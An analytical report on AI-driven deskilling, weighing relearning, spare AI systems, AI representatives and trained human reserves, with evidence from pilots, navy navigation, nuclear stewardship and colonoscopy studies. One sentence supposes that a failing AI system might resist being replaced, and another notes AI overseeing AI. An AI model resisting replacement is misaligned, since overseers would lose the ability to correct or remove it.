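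Tapani Rinta-Kahila studied a firm whose accountants could no longer do a routine task after the firm removed their software. He told iTnews' *AI and skillsets* that "the train has gone" because people already rely on technology, and that the useful question is which skills they should keep. His example is a pilot's ability to fly when the automation fails or does the wrong thing.

Preserving every old skill would be wasteful, because a skill is useless as a backup once nobody wants what it produces. Farriery faded because people stopped travelling by horse. But hospitals will still need correct diagnoses after AI takes over making them, so people's diagnostic skill will remain valuable for checking the AI's work, even if the AI is faster and usually better. Narayanan sees that his students need to become fluent with AI but may never learn enough to tell whether its answers are right. Appiah's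 pencil is reassuring because each part of the network contains somebody who understands it. If AI ran every part, the pencils might still be good, but nobody could explain why a batch had gone wrong.

Workers may also lose a great deal without customers noticing. Newspaper readers barely noticed the end of manual typesetting, but typesetters could no longer stop a paper from coming out by striking. Newport, in *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling*, recalls Harry Braverman's 1974 argument that workers become easier to control as they hand skilled activity to machines. In the past, new occupations gave later generations new bargaining power, but that will happen again only if the new occupations need people.

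### Learning again when the need returns

If an AI system fails and firms suddenly need bookkeepers, wages for bookkeeping will rise and more people will train for it. Caosun and Aral's equation gives a rough idea of the delay. With a learning speed of 0.3 a year, as in the earlier example, a worker who has fallen to half of their potential and stops using AI will be back at 75 per cent after 2.3 years and at 90 per cent after 5.4 years. Real skills return at very different speeds, and a two-year delay that might be tolerable in bookkeeping would be disastrous in an intensive care unit.

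Societies have often repaired harm after it happened. Narayanan and Kapoor list steamboats, mining, meatpacking and aviation among the industries in which companies once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the costs. After the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading. In their reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that 15-year-olds could once take down leading shopping sites and search engines. Programmers responded with better testing and faster repairs, and companies began paying people to report security flaws.

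In all these cases, the people who made the repairs still had their skills. Steamboat explosions did not make engineers forget how boilers work, and computer worms did not make programmers worse at programming. The history is therefore good evidence that societies can fix harm done by AI while they still have competent engineers and inspectors, but much weaker evidence that they could recover after losing those people.

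Relearning lost skills can make people both a backup for AI and a check on it again, if they have enough time. It restores workers' leverage only if employers need them again. A translator may recover every lost skill and still have no bargaining power, because clients can go back to using AI once it works again.

### Replacing one AI with another

An institution may not need to rebuild its human skills if it can replace a failed AI with a different one. Open-weight models make replacement easier because their developers publish the numerical parameters that determine how the models behave. Anyone with suitable computers can keep a copy and run it, even if the original supplier goes bankrupt or withdraws its service.

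Of the proposed remedies, this one is most like a central bank's emergency lending. A technician can copy a model in hours, whereas training a surgeon takes more than a decade. A hospital that loses its AI supplier might have a substitute within a week if it has the computers, its records are intact, and its staff know how to connect and test the new system.

The substitute must also be free of whatever disabled the original. Short notes that Wildavsky himself said backups work only if their failures are independent. Suppose two systems each fail on one day in a hundred. If their failures are independent, both will be down on one day in 10,000. If half of each system's failures come from a shared cause, such as the same cloud provider or a flaw in the same underlying model, both will be down on about one day in 200, which is 50 times as often. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument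 against restricting powerful AI to a few companies. They argue that when many products rely on one model, an attacker can exploit the same weakness in all of them, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

A second supplier can therefore be an excellent backup, and often a better one than a human reserve. A bank that processes millions of payments an hour, for example, could not go back to processing them manually.

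A second AI is a less satisfactory check. Narayanan and Kapoor mention using language models as automated judges, and having simpler, more reliable systems oversee more capable ones. These arrangements can catch many errors, but someone has to decide which system is right when they disagree, and nobody may notice when both make the same mistake. A hospital that compares two diagnostic systems needs fewer doctors who can examine patients than it would without the second system, but it still needs some, or at least a dependable record of what happened to earlier patients.

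Switching suppliers does not give displaced workers more leverage. Dockers who have lost their jobs to one company's robots, for example, gain no influence when the port buys robots from another.

Replacement may also be impossible if the failing system can resist it, and people can learn from a failure only if they are still free to respond to it. In *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, Baum finds resilience and risk analysis about equally suitable for poorly understood threats in general, but considers resilience less suitable for superintelligent AI.

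### AI as teacher and record-keeper

AI could also help people relearn what they have lost. Narayanan told Lichtenberg that he has built about 50 learning apps for his two young children and can make one in 15 minutes. One of them, a phonics tool, helped his son start reading at three. If parents and colleges could do the same for other subjects, retraining programmes might not have to wait for scarce teachers to write the courses. AI could also record how experts work before they retire, and answer questions about it decades later.

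But Narayanan is an experienced teacher who could judge whether the apps were any good. Lichtenberg pointed out that most people lack this advantage, and Narayanan largely agreed. A country that has lost its experts might struggle to tell a good AI course from one that teaches plausible mistakes.

Another difficulty is that much of what organisations know is tacit, and AI systems can't learn it just by reading documents. Narayanan and Kapoor give this as a reason AI will spread slowly. A slow spread gives people more time to adapt, but an AI archive will lack some of the tacit knowledge a new generation would need. Recording and simulation may narrow this gap, although trainees will still need practice on real cases.

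AI teaching works best for rebuilding human skills as a backup, since instructors can test whether trainees can do the job without help. It is riskier for training people to check AI's work. Doctors who learn medicine from the same AI they will later supervise, for example, may learn its mistakes too. Teaching with a different AI, or testing trainees against patients' actual outcomes, would reduce this risk.

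### Influence without work

Better training and spare AI systems would not help people whose influence depended on others needing their work. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series, argues that powerful companies and states will lose their incentive to care about people once AI can do their jobs.

One common response is to build AI that helps workers rather than replacing them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts this would achieve much. In a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025), he argued that it might only delay full automation slightly. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), he adds that companies already have huge incentives to build such tools, and that the tools may also speed up AI development. He thinks open-source and local AI would struggle to compete with the largest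 companies, and that forcing those companies to publish highly capable models would be dangerous.

Greenblatt would rather give everyone an AI representative that answers to its user. It could invest a person's savings as skilfully as a large fund, or warn voters that they are about to lose control of their government. To make this possible, he would require AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models. Those firms would compete to serve users faithfully. Some safeguards would stay in place against uses such as making biological weapons. Greenblatt wrote the post in about an hour and a half and presents the proposals as quick guesses. He also thinks AI is unlikely to disempower everyone in this gradual way, though it could well concentrate power in a small group.

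Several commenters on Greenblatt's post were unconvinced. One argued that as long as human skill affects how well people use AI, corporate legal teams will use it better than ordinary workers, and that by the time skill no longer matters, those workers will have little bargaining power. The same commenter expected governments to demand that the representatives put obeying the law first, which would let governments change the representatives' loyalties by changing the law. Another asked what one person's modest model could do against a government running tens of thousands of stronger ones. A more hopeful commenter replied that powerful groups compete with each other, so some of them would want to protect the system.

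Greenblatt's proposal assumes that people will still have some power for their representatives to use. Defenders of adaptation think they will, because law, property and voting can all preserve people's influence without their labour. Retirees, for example, live on pensions and investments, have the same vote as everyone else, and rely on courts to protect property they could not defend by force. If citizens owned shares in the companies that run on AI, they could profit from automation and vote on how those companies behave.

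Property may protect people's living standards better than it protects their influence. Suppose ordinary people own half of all wealth and earn 4 per cent a year on it, while the owners of the most capable AI hold the other half and earn 8 per cent. If everyone reinvests their returns, ordinary people's wealth more than triples in 30 years, but their share of all wealth falls from 50 to about 24 per cent. They could afford much more than before and still lose most contests over land, media or political campaigns. Faithful AI representatives could help by earning them the same higher return.

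People might also get used to this decline without reversing it. In *Resilience in the AI Era Takes Two Forms*, Tauchnitz (2026) distinguishes adaptive coping from resilience that supports people's agency, and warns that too much coping can erode moral clarity and action.

Votes and legal rights do not shrink in this way, but somebody has to uphold them. Today's retirees can count on support from working relatives, and from judges and police officers who expect to retire themselves. A government that no longer needed its citizens might respect these rights less, as happens in the oil states Kulveit and colleagues describe. People would therefore have the best chance to secure strong rights, broad share ownership and loyal AI representatives while governments and employers still depend on them.

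## The case for keeping a trained human reserve

Some people who expect AI to do most work doubt that anyone could restore lost skills quickly if it failed. They would therefore pay people in advance to stay practised. For example, a hospital might let AI help with most scans but have its radiologists read some without it every week.

Such a reserve would be more like the Bank of England's in 1866 than the money that central banks create today, because somebody has to build it up beforehand, it costs money every year, and it can run out. The idea also overlaps with the case for limits, because requiring people to practise restricts what they can delegate. But the restriction is mild, since AI can still do most of the work.

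Airline pilots, naval officers and nuclear weapons designers have had to stay competent at things they rarely or never do. Their experience gives some idea of how well a reserve might work.

### Airline pilots who seldom fly by hand

The automatic systems in a modern airliner can control it from just after take-off until landing, but the pilots have to take over if those systems fail. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent airlines a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*. It reported an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand at suitable times, such as when their workload was low. The European regulator, EASA (2013), gave similar advice.

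Three years later, the DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA did not know whether its alert had changed anything (*Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation*, 2016). Of the nine airlines its auditors visited, only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One airline restricted hand-flying to "low-threat" environments, but its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. Formal tests could miss the problem. A pilot who tested others for the FAA told the auditors that most of them switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the chance of a mistake.

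The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) asked airlines to encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, with the captain deciding when this was safe. It also advised against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supported them.

Pilots must practice some manual flying, but only in training. A rule published in November 2013 gave airlines until 2019 to start training pilots in tasks such as hand-flown arrivals and recovery from a bounced landing. The FAA's current guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), warns that pilots may know the standard exercises so well that the exercises don't measure their underlying skill. It recommends adding unexpected ones, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual guidance from instruments and controllers.

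Pilots still do very little hand-flying in their routine work. *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from RASG-PA, an aviation safety group for the Americas, reports an average of less than five minutes of manual flight time in a sample of three large airlines. Some pilots avoid hand-flying because they fear punishment if the aircraft's data recorder shows them straying from the ideal path, so the group asked airlines to tolerate more variation on hand-flown flights. Massy-Beresford and Broderick report in *ICAO Study* that a working group of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, found many pilots too reliant on automation and weak at basic hand-flying.

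Pilots seem to get little practice at flying by hand despite a decade of encouragement, though without comparable figures from 2013 it is unclear whether the amount has risen or fallen. Automation has made flying much safer overall, so airlines have good reason to use it most of the time.

### Navigating by the stars again

The US Navy gave up a backup skill and later restored it. Officers had long used a sextant to work out their ship's position from the height of stars above the horizon. The Navy stopped teaching this in 2006 because satellite navigation made it look unnecessary. It reversed that decision partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellite signals. Training returned for ships' navigators in 2011 and at the Naval Academy in 2015, the Capital Gazette, a local newspaper, reported that year. The academy began with about three hours of instruction.

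A sextant gives a position to within a mile or two, which is accurate enough to cross an ocean but not to enter a harbour in fog. Three hours of instruction is also very little for a skill that takes practice. There seems to be no public test of how well crews trained this way would manage in a long satellite outage.

The Navy could restart training in celestial navigation cheaply because other people had kept the skill. International standards still required merchant officers to learn it, and the US Merchant Marine Academy had gone on teaching it. Textbooks described the method completely, and the stars' positions had barely changed. A hospital would find it much harder to revive a surgical technique that every other hospital had dropped.

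### Nuclear weapons expertise without nuclear tests

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing after September 1992. Until then, weapons designers had learned partly by predicting what a device would do and then detonating it. In November 1993, Congress passed a law creating the Stockpile Stewardship Program. One of the program's stated purposes was to preserve the country's core technical competence in nuclear weapons.

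The programme gives scientists other ways to find out when they are wrong. They take warheads apart to look for signs of ageing and compare computer simulations with records of more than 1,000 earlier tests. They also use conventional explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. At the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, they study fusion on a tiny scale. In December 2022 a fusion experiment there released more energy than the lasers had delivered to the target.

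Every year, the directors of the three weapons laboratories must assess for the President whether the weapons are still safe and reliable, and whether the country needs to resume testing to be sure. In the three decades after the last test, they never concluded that testing was needed.

This is fairly good evidence that an institution can keep people competent without the activity that once trained them, but weaker evidence that younger scientists could design a completely new weapon, because no such weapon has been tested in an explosion. The programme is also very expensive. Congress provided about $19 billion for nuclear weapons activities in the 2024 financial year, although much of that pays for modernising warheads and factories. Few hospitals or tax offices could expect similar funding, but they could copy the annual assessment, in which a named person has to say whether the competence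 is still there.

### What a minimum amount of practice would cost

The simplest rule for ordinary workplaces would be to have people do a minimum share of cases without AI. Suppose an office handles 1,000 insurance claims a week, and a claim takes 30 minutes without AI and 18 minutes with it. If staff use AI for every claim, the work takes 300 hours. If they do 20 per cent of claims without AI, those 200 claims take 100 hours and the other 800 take 240, for a total of 340. Keeping the reserve requires about 13 per cent more labour than using AI for every claim, but the office still saves 160 of the 200 hours that AI could save it.

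As AI gets faster, keeping a reserve adds a larger percentage to total working hours. If an aided claim takes six minutes, full AI use requires 100 hours a week, while the same 20 per cent rule requires 180, which is 80 per cent more. Competitors without a reserve would therefore have a much larger cost advantage. An office could lower the share, but then each person would get less practice.

The amount of practice people need depends on the skill. In Caosun and Aral's equation, someone who does a fifth of their work unaided ends up with only a fifth of their potential skill. Real skills may not fall in proportion to unaided work, and a simulated organisation has benefited from about this much practice, but regulators would probably have to test people to find the right share.

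Staff should not choose which cases they handle without AI, because they would be tempted to pick easy ones. If the office chooses at random, staff see the normal mix of work but still get little practice with rare problems. Suppose each person handles about 1,000 claims a year without AI, and one claim in 1,000 involves an elaborate fraud. Each person would then see only about one such fraud a year, so they would also need to practise on simulated cases, as pilots do.

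Practising on real cases without AI may also harm the people involved. If radiologists miss 4 per cent of tumours without AI and 2 per cent with it, a hospital that handles 200 tumour cases without AI will miss four more tumours. It can avoid most of this harm by running the AI after the radiologist has recorded a conclusion, and having a colleague look again when the two disagree. The same hours that keep radiologists in practice would then also show the hospital how often they and the AI are wrong. In the claims office, if staff and the AI disagreed on 5 per cent of the 200 unaided claims and each second look took 30 minutes, this would add five hours of work a week.

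### Deciding who practises on what

A fixed share is easy to enforce but doesn't account for who needs practice. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework by researchers at Google DeepMind, suggests that the system assigning tasks should occasionally give people work that an AI could do more efficiently, purely to maintain their skills. Experts who judge an AI's work might also have to write down their reasons, or imagine in advance how the decision could fail, so that they stay engaged.

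For trainees, the framework proposes software that tracks their progress and gives them tasks just beyond what they can do. An AI might first provide a template for a legal contract, then only an outline, and eventually nothing. The researchers think this would work better than having trainees watch an AI do the job. A reserve needs newly trained people because one made up only of experienced staff will disappear when they retire. This is still a proposal, and no trial has shown that people trained this way become as good as those who learned on the job before AI.

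*Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) simulated a related problem, in which a job passes through several specialised stages and there are too few people to review all of them. Each review improves both human expertise and the AI, so the best place for the next review keeps changing. Assigning reviewers according to how those abilities developed gave better results than the best schedule fixed in advance, and a simple priority rule kept almost all of the gain.

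These results support the FAA's preference for judgement over quotas, but only if someone measures skill. The nine airlines in the audit had plenty of discretion, and most did not know how often their pilots used the autopilot. A sensible rule might set a low minimum of practice for everybody and give more to those who do badly when tested without AI.

### Who would pay for it

Organisations will tend to keep too small a reserve if they can borrow from others. Suppose ten hospitals can each keep a team of practised surgeons for $1 million a year. Each team would save its own hospital an expected $400,000 a year in losses from AI failures, and each of the other nine $100,000, because they could borrow it in an emergency. The team would be worth $1.3 million a year to the group but only $400,000 to the hospital that pays for it, so each hospital would rather the others kept one. A regulator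 could require all ten to keep a team, or charge them a levy to fund a shared one, much as banks pay for deposit insurance.

Customers might pay for a reserve if they could tell which firms had one, but this is difficult when AI makes every firm's reports look equally good. In *Insuring the Fallback*, Bauer (2026) studies a firm that tries to prove its competence by promising to pay damages for mistakes. In Bauer's example, the AI fails on a quarter of jobs. A firm with practised staff catches 84 per cent of these failures, while an unpractised firm catches 17 per cent. The same promise costs the unpractised firm about five times as much in expected damages, so it has less reason to make it.

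The promise distinguishes the two firms only for jobs within a certain range of value. On a very small job, even the practised firm gains too little from proving its skill to justify the expense. On a very large one, the unpractised firm gains so much by appearing competent that it will make the same promise. The range is wider if the promise costs the unpractised firm much more than it costs the practised one.

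An insurer can back a larger promise than a firm could afford alone. But if the insurer charges every firm the same premium, the insured part of the promise costs them all the same and says nothing about their skill. Only the damages that a firm would pay itself still separate the practised firm from the bluffer. Bauer proves that the greatest possible width of the range is proportional to

W + (1 + loading) × q × K

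W is the firm's own capital and K is the insurer's capacity, the most it can pay. The loading is the insurer's markup on expected claims, so a 25 per cent markup is a loading of 0.25. The audit precision q ranges from 0, if the insurer does not inspect the firm's practice, to 1, if it always finds out how skilled the firm is. A precise audit lets the insurer charge the unpractised firm for its additional expected claims, plus the markup. If q is 0, the second term is zero however large K is.

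The table uses Bauer's illustrative values, read as millions of dollars. The firm has capital of $1.2 million, the insurer has a capacity of $1.8 million, and the markup is 25 per cent. In each case the firm makes the largest promise that it and any insurer can back.

| Insurance | Result of the formula | Jobs on which the promise identifies a practised firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | $0.2 million to $1.1 million |
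| Same premium for all, no inspection | 1.2 | $1.1 million to $2.0 million |
| Inspection with a precision of 0.45 | 2.2 | $0.7 million to $2.4 million |
| Perfect inspection | 3.45 | $0.3 million to $2.9 million |

Insurance without inspection lets the practised firm prove itself on larger jobs, but no longer on small ones. The range of jobs on which it can do so shifts because the firm now pays part of the cost of insuring unpractised firms. The range stays $0.9 million wide, even if the insurer's capacity doubles. To widen it, the insurer has to inspect things like training logs, staffing and drills in which people handle AI failures.

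Insurers may not want to audit firms. In Bauer's model, an insurer acting alone never does, because audits cost money and would end the overcharge on practised firms. Even the audit precision that is best for the firm, the insurer and the clients together is only 0.08 at the audit costs Bauer assumes. Better AI also weakens the scheme by narrowing the gap between practised and unpractised firms, which makes it impossible to certify skill on smaller jobs. Bauer works for a compliance company and offers no data on real insurers. The formula is useful mainly as a warning that a large insurance market would not by itself keep anyone in practice.

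The same warning applies to government insurance. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes making the state the insurer of last resort for AI disasters that private insurers can't cover. AI developers would have to join the scheme and pay fees based on experts' estimates of the risk they create, which would help fund safety research. This could make developers more careful, but after a failure the scheme would provide money without restoring lost skills. A hospital could use the money to compensate injured patients or hire surgeons from elsewhere, but if few practising surgeons were left, hospitals would mostly bid up their wages.

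### Stale skills, budget cuts and large failures

A reserve can become obsolete even if its members practise constantly. Celestial navigation and old warheads change slowly, but tax law changes every year, and a business may reorganise its work around AI until the old method no longer works. Staff who once handled claims on paper can't go back to it if the records exist only in a form that people can't read without the AI. Practising on current cases reduces this problem because people soon discover which documents or tools are missing. A separate team of retired experts would be cheaper to organise but would probably fall behind sooner.

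Managers also need to measure the reserve against a fixed standard. Heydari points out that a human-AI team's advantage over unaided workers can grow even as both get worse. If the team's score falls from 90 to 85 while the unaided workers' score falls from 80 to 70, the apparent benefit of AI grows from 10 points to 15. A manager who looked only at that benefit might cut practice time just as people needed more of it.

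Budget cuts are a serious threat to a reserve because it seems wasteful while the AI works. The Navy dropped celestial navigation when satellites were working well. Sahoo's proposal to protect preventive budgets with a supermajority would help public bodies, but a private firm can keep the reserve on its books and quietly stop giving people time to practise. Regulators could make permission to use AI depend on how well staff do in tests without it. A hospital whose radiologists failed would have to use AI less until they passed, much as a bank short of capital must restrict its dividends. Managers would then have a reason to protect practice even in years without an AI failure.

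The claims office shows how a reserve can be too small. When an aided claim takes 18 minutes, the office employs people for 340 hours a week. If the AI fails, they can process only 680 of the 1,000 weekly claims, and after a month they will be almost 1,300 behind. If an aided claim takes six minutes, the office employs people for only 180 hours a week, enough to process 360 claims without the AI. It could borrow staff if only its own system failed, but a fault in a model used by the whole industry would leave every office short of staff at once.

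Some services could manage by postponing less urgent work. An insurer can pay claims for burned-down houses before claims for lost luggage, but a power grid has to match supply and demand every second. For grids and intensive care units, the reserve would have to be large enough to take over immediately, at least at the level needed to keep people safe.

In slower emergencies, a small reserve could be valuable because its members can teach. Suppose a country needs 10,000 tax inspectors who can work without AI and has kept only 400. If each inspector can train four others in a year, and the trainees can then teach too, there will be 2,000 after one year and 10,000 after two. Real trainees would often need longer before they could teach, but a country with no practised inspectors would first have to work out what to teach. The 400 would also have to teach during the crisis, when every tax office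 would need them for inspections.

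## Whether individual skills fade with AI use and how well they return

The faster people can regain a lost skill, the smaller the trained reserve needs to be. If most radiologists would regain their full skill after a month without AI, a hospital needs only enough practised staff to cover that month. If they would never regain it, the hospital has to keep every radiologist it might need in constant practice.

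Research on AI use has not settled whether lost skills return, though people often cite it as if it had. They tend to merge three different problems. Some people do worse when they have to work without the AI. Others never learn a task because the AI did it for them. And some people might be unable to learn or relearn a skill even with plenty of practice and good teaching. Only the third problem would make the loss irreversible. Researchers have studied unaided performance and learning in some detail but have barely begun to study relearning after AI use.

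### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling is the fall in endoscopists' detection rates mentioned earlier. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses records from four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor inspects the bowel. The clinics used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors were all specialists who had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards.

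Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap, but other things changed that winter too. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more people from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The patients were also slightly younger, though age can't explain much of the fall. The doctors found adenomas in about 36 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and 15 per cent of younger ones, so for age alone to account for the fall, the share of older patients would have had to drop by nearly 30 percentage points. The median age fell only from 62 to 59, and the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas. But the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, so it is hard to tell whether those from the waiting lists were healthier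 in other ways.

Some of the other results don't fit well with a loss of skill. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per patient as before. The largest drop, 12 percentage points, came at the clinic with the highest initial rate, and rates tend to fall after an unusually good quarter. Even with the AI running, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, less often than before the clinics had AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefits by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse, but a change in the patients could produce the same numbers.

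Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study also lacks data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends looking while pulling the instrument out. If doctors at the busier clinics hurried, they could have missed more growths without losing any skill. Zhou's own hospital tried a similar AI system for three months, saw no significant benefit and stopped using it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

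Even if AI did cause the fall in detection rates, the doctors may not have lost any knowledge. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that they became less motivated and focused when the AI was off. An inattentive doctor might recover within days, whereas one who no longer recognises a flat adenoma needs retraining, but both could have the same detection rate.

Lower effort probably also explains much of the drop in some short experiments. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, people solved 12 fraction problems with AI and then lost access to it. They solved fewer of the remaining problems than people who had never had it, and skipped more of them. People don't forget how to do fractions in a few minutes, but some participants may never have known how, since the researchers could not screen out those who had passed the early problems only with the AI's help.

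### After doctors stop using AI

A Norwegian trial came closer to measuring recovery. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three clinics who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. They did 5,013 colonoscopies. The table shows the share in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

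| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients where necessary and found no significant change between the first and last stages in either group. Among the experienced doctors, the colonoscopies in the last stage took place an average of about four months after those in the AI stage. If these doctors lost any skill, they seem to have regained most of it within months.

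The result is reassuring but imprecise. A permanent loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely, but the margin of error leaves room for a lasting fall of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors. The trial would also have missed a decline in spotting polyps under 5 millimetres. The less experienced doctors' results are harder to interpret because an average of 17 months passed between their first and last stages. They might have been expected to improve in that time, so a flat result could conceal some lost learning. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last stage.

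Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the fall seen in Poland may have been a temporary effect that disappears once doctors stop using AI. Their trial can't confirm this, because they didn't test anyone without AI during the middle stage. The Norwegian doctors may have lost skill and regained it, or never lost any.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection held up over three years of using AI for some colonoscopies. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, points out that the doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without the AI as with it, although the two groups of patients were well matched. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors by drawing attention to trivial growths. If so, the doctors kept their skill but used it less well when the AI was on.

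To settle the dispute, researchers would need to test people without AI before and at intervals during the period when they use it, then take it away and keep testing them for several months. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study did all of this. It would also help to train beginners in the same task. If former experts needed 50 cases to regain their old standard and beginners needed 300 to reach it, most of the old skill would have survived, even if the experts did very badly on their first day without AI.

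### Relearning an old skill

In *Memory* (1885), Hermann Ebbinghaus described memorising lists of nonsense syllables and later timing himself as he learned them again. Relearning took about a third less time than first learning after a day, and about a fifth less after a month, even though he could no longer recite most of what he had learned. For *Factors in the Retention and Relearning of Perceptual-Motor Skill* (1962), Fleishman and Parker trained people to track a target with aircraft-style controls. After gaps of up to two years, they had lost little skill and regained it within minutes of practice.

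Skills that depend more on thinking seem to fade faster. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined results from 53 articles and found that performance declined less on physical tasks than on cognitive ones. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations on average, which would put a typical person below about 90% of people who had just finished training.

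Casner and colleagues (2014) found a similar pattern in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, a study of 16 airline pilots flying a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Most could still control the aircraft by hand and scan the instruments properly, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered while the automation was flying did worse at these tasks. Extra hand-flying could therefore exercise only the skills pilots are least likely to lose, unless they also have to navigate and diagnose faults themselves.

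This older research gives some grounds for optimism about experts who have let AI take over their work. Caosun and Aral's equation, in which relearning is as slow as first learning, may be too pessimistic about them. But generative AI mostly takes over cognitive tasks, and cognitive skills fade faster. Experiments with syllables and simple controls are also weak evidence of how long a tax inspector or a surgeon would need to relearn their work.

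### Students and programmers who learned less

Experiments on learning are easier to interpret because researchers can decide at random who gets the AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports that the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group was also not significantly faster at the tasks.

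The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the developers without AI had made more mistakes and had to fix them. This is worrying if people are expected to check AI's work. Inexperience doesn't explain the result, because the AI group did worse at every level of experience. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half reported at least seven years of coding. The AI group failed to learn something new, which is different from losing an old skill. Shen and Tamkin had also told participants to work as fast as possible and tested them straight afterwards, so the quiz didn't measure whether they would have had trouble learning the material later.

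Scores varied widely with how the developers used the assistant. The four who had it write everything averaged 39 per cent. Seven others, who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors, averaged 65 per cent, almost as much as the group without AI. They took about two and a half minutes longer than the first four. These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so those who were already better learners may have asked better questions.

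Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes a much larger experiment, in which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues compared two AI tools among nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. While practising maths, one group could use an ordinary chatbot, another had an AI tutor that gave hints with input from teachers, and a third had no AI. The chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the tutor raised them by 127 per cent. In an exam without AI, the chatbot group then scored 17 per cent lower than students who had practised without it, while the tutor group did about as well as those students. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, points out that the tutor did not detectably improve exam results, despite the higher practice scores.

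Ordinary chatbots do not always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those who had not. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. Most students who used AI asked it to explain things. A small minority had it do the work for them, and graders rated their first essays far above those of students without AI, but this advantage had disappeared when they wrote another essay unaided a week later.

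These students may have done well partly because their study time was fixed. Both groups worked for about 33 minutes, so those with AI spent the time they saved on reading and searching. Outside a laboratory, they might have stopped early. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used data from a commercial learning platform covering nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, and found that students spent less time on maths problems that AI could solve and learned less from them. Fan (2026) notes in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that these students' results fell in supervised tests but rose in unsupervised ones, where they could use AI.

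Few researchers have tested people more than about a week after they used AI. Fan describes one experiment with 120 participants in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test after 45 days. They had retained less, but the test does not show that they would have struggled to relearn the material.

AI can also help people learn if they do the work and it comments on their attempts. In another experiment that Fan describes, 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by about one standard deviation on most measures. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly steered some learners towards doing more of the thinking themselves, for example by withholding answers or having them take notes. In four of the six, those learners did better in later tests. A retraining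 programme could use AI in this way, which might help people regain lost skills faster.

### Workers who kept what they had learned

Some people get better at their jobs by working with AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents, some of whom had an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats. Tsipursky reports that agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour on average, and that new and less skilled agents gained most. During outages, agents who had used the assistant kept some of their gains. They may have learned from how customers reacted to its suggestions. Tsipursky warns that the study covers one kind of work at one firm, and that outages give weaker evidence than a planned test would.

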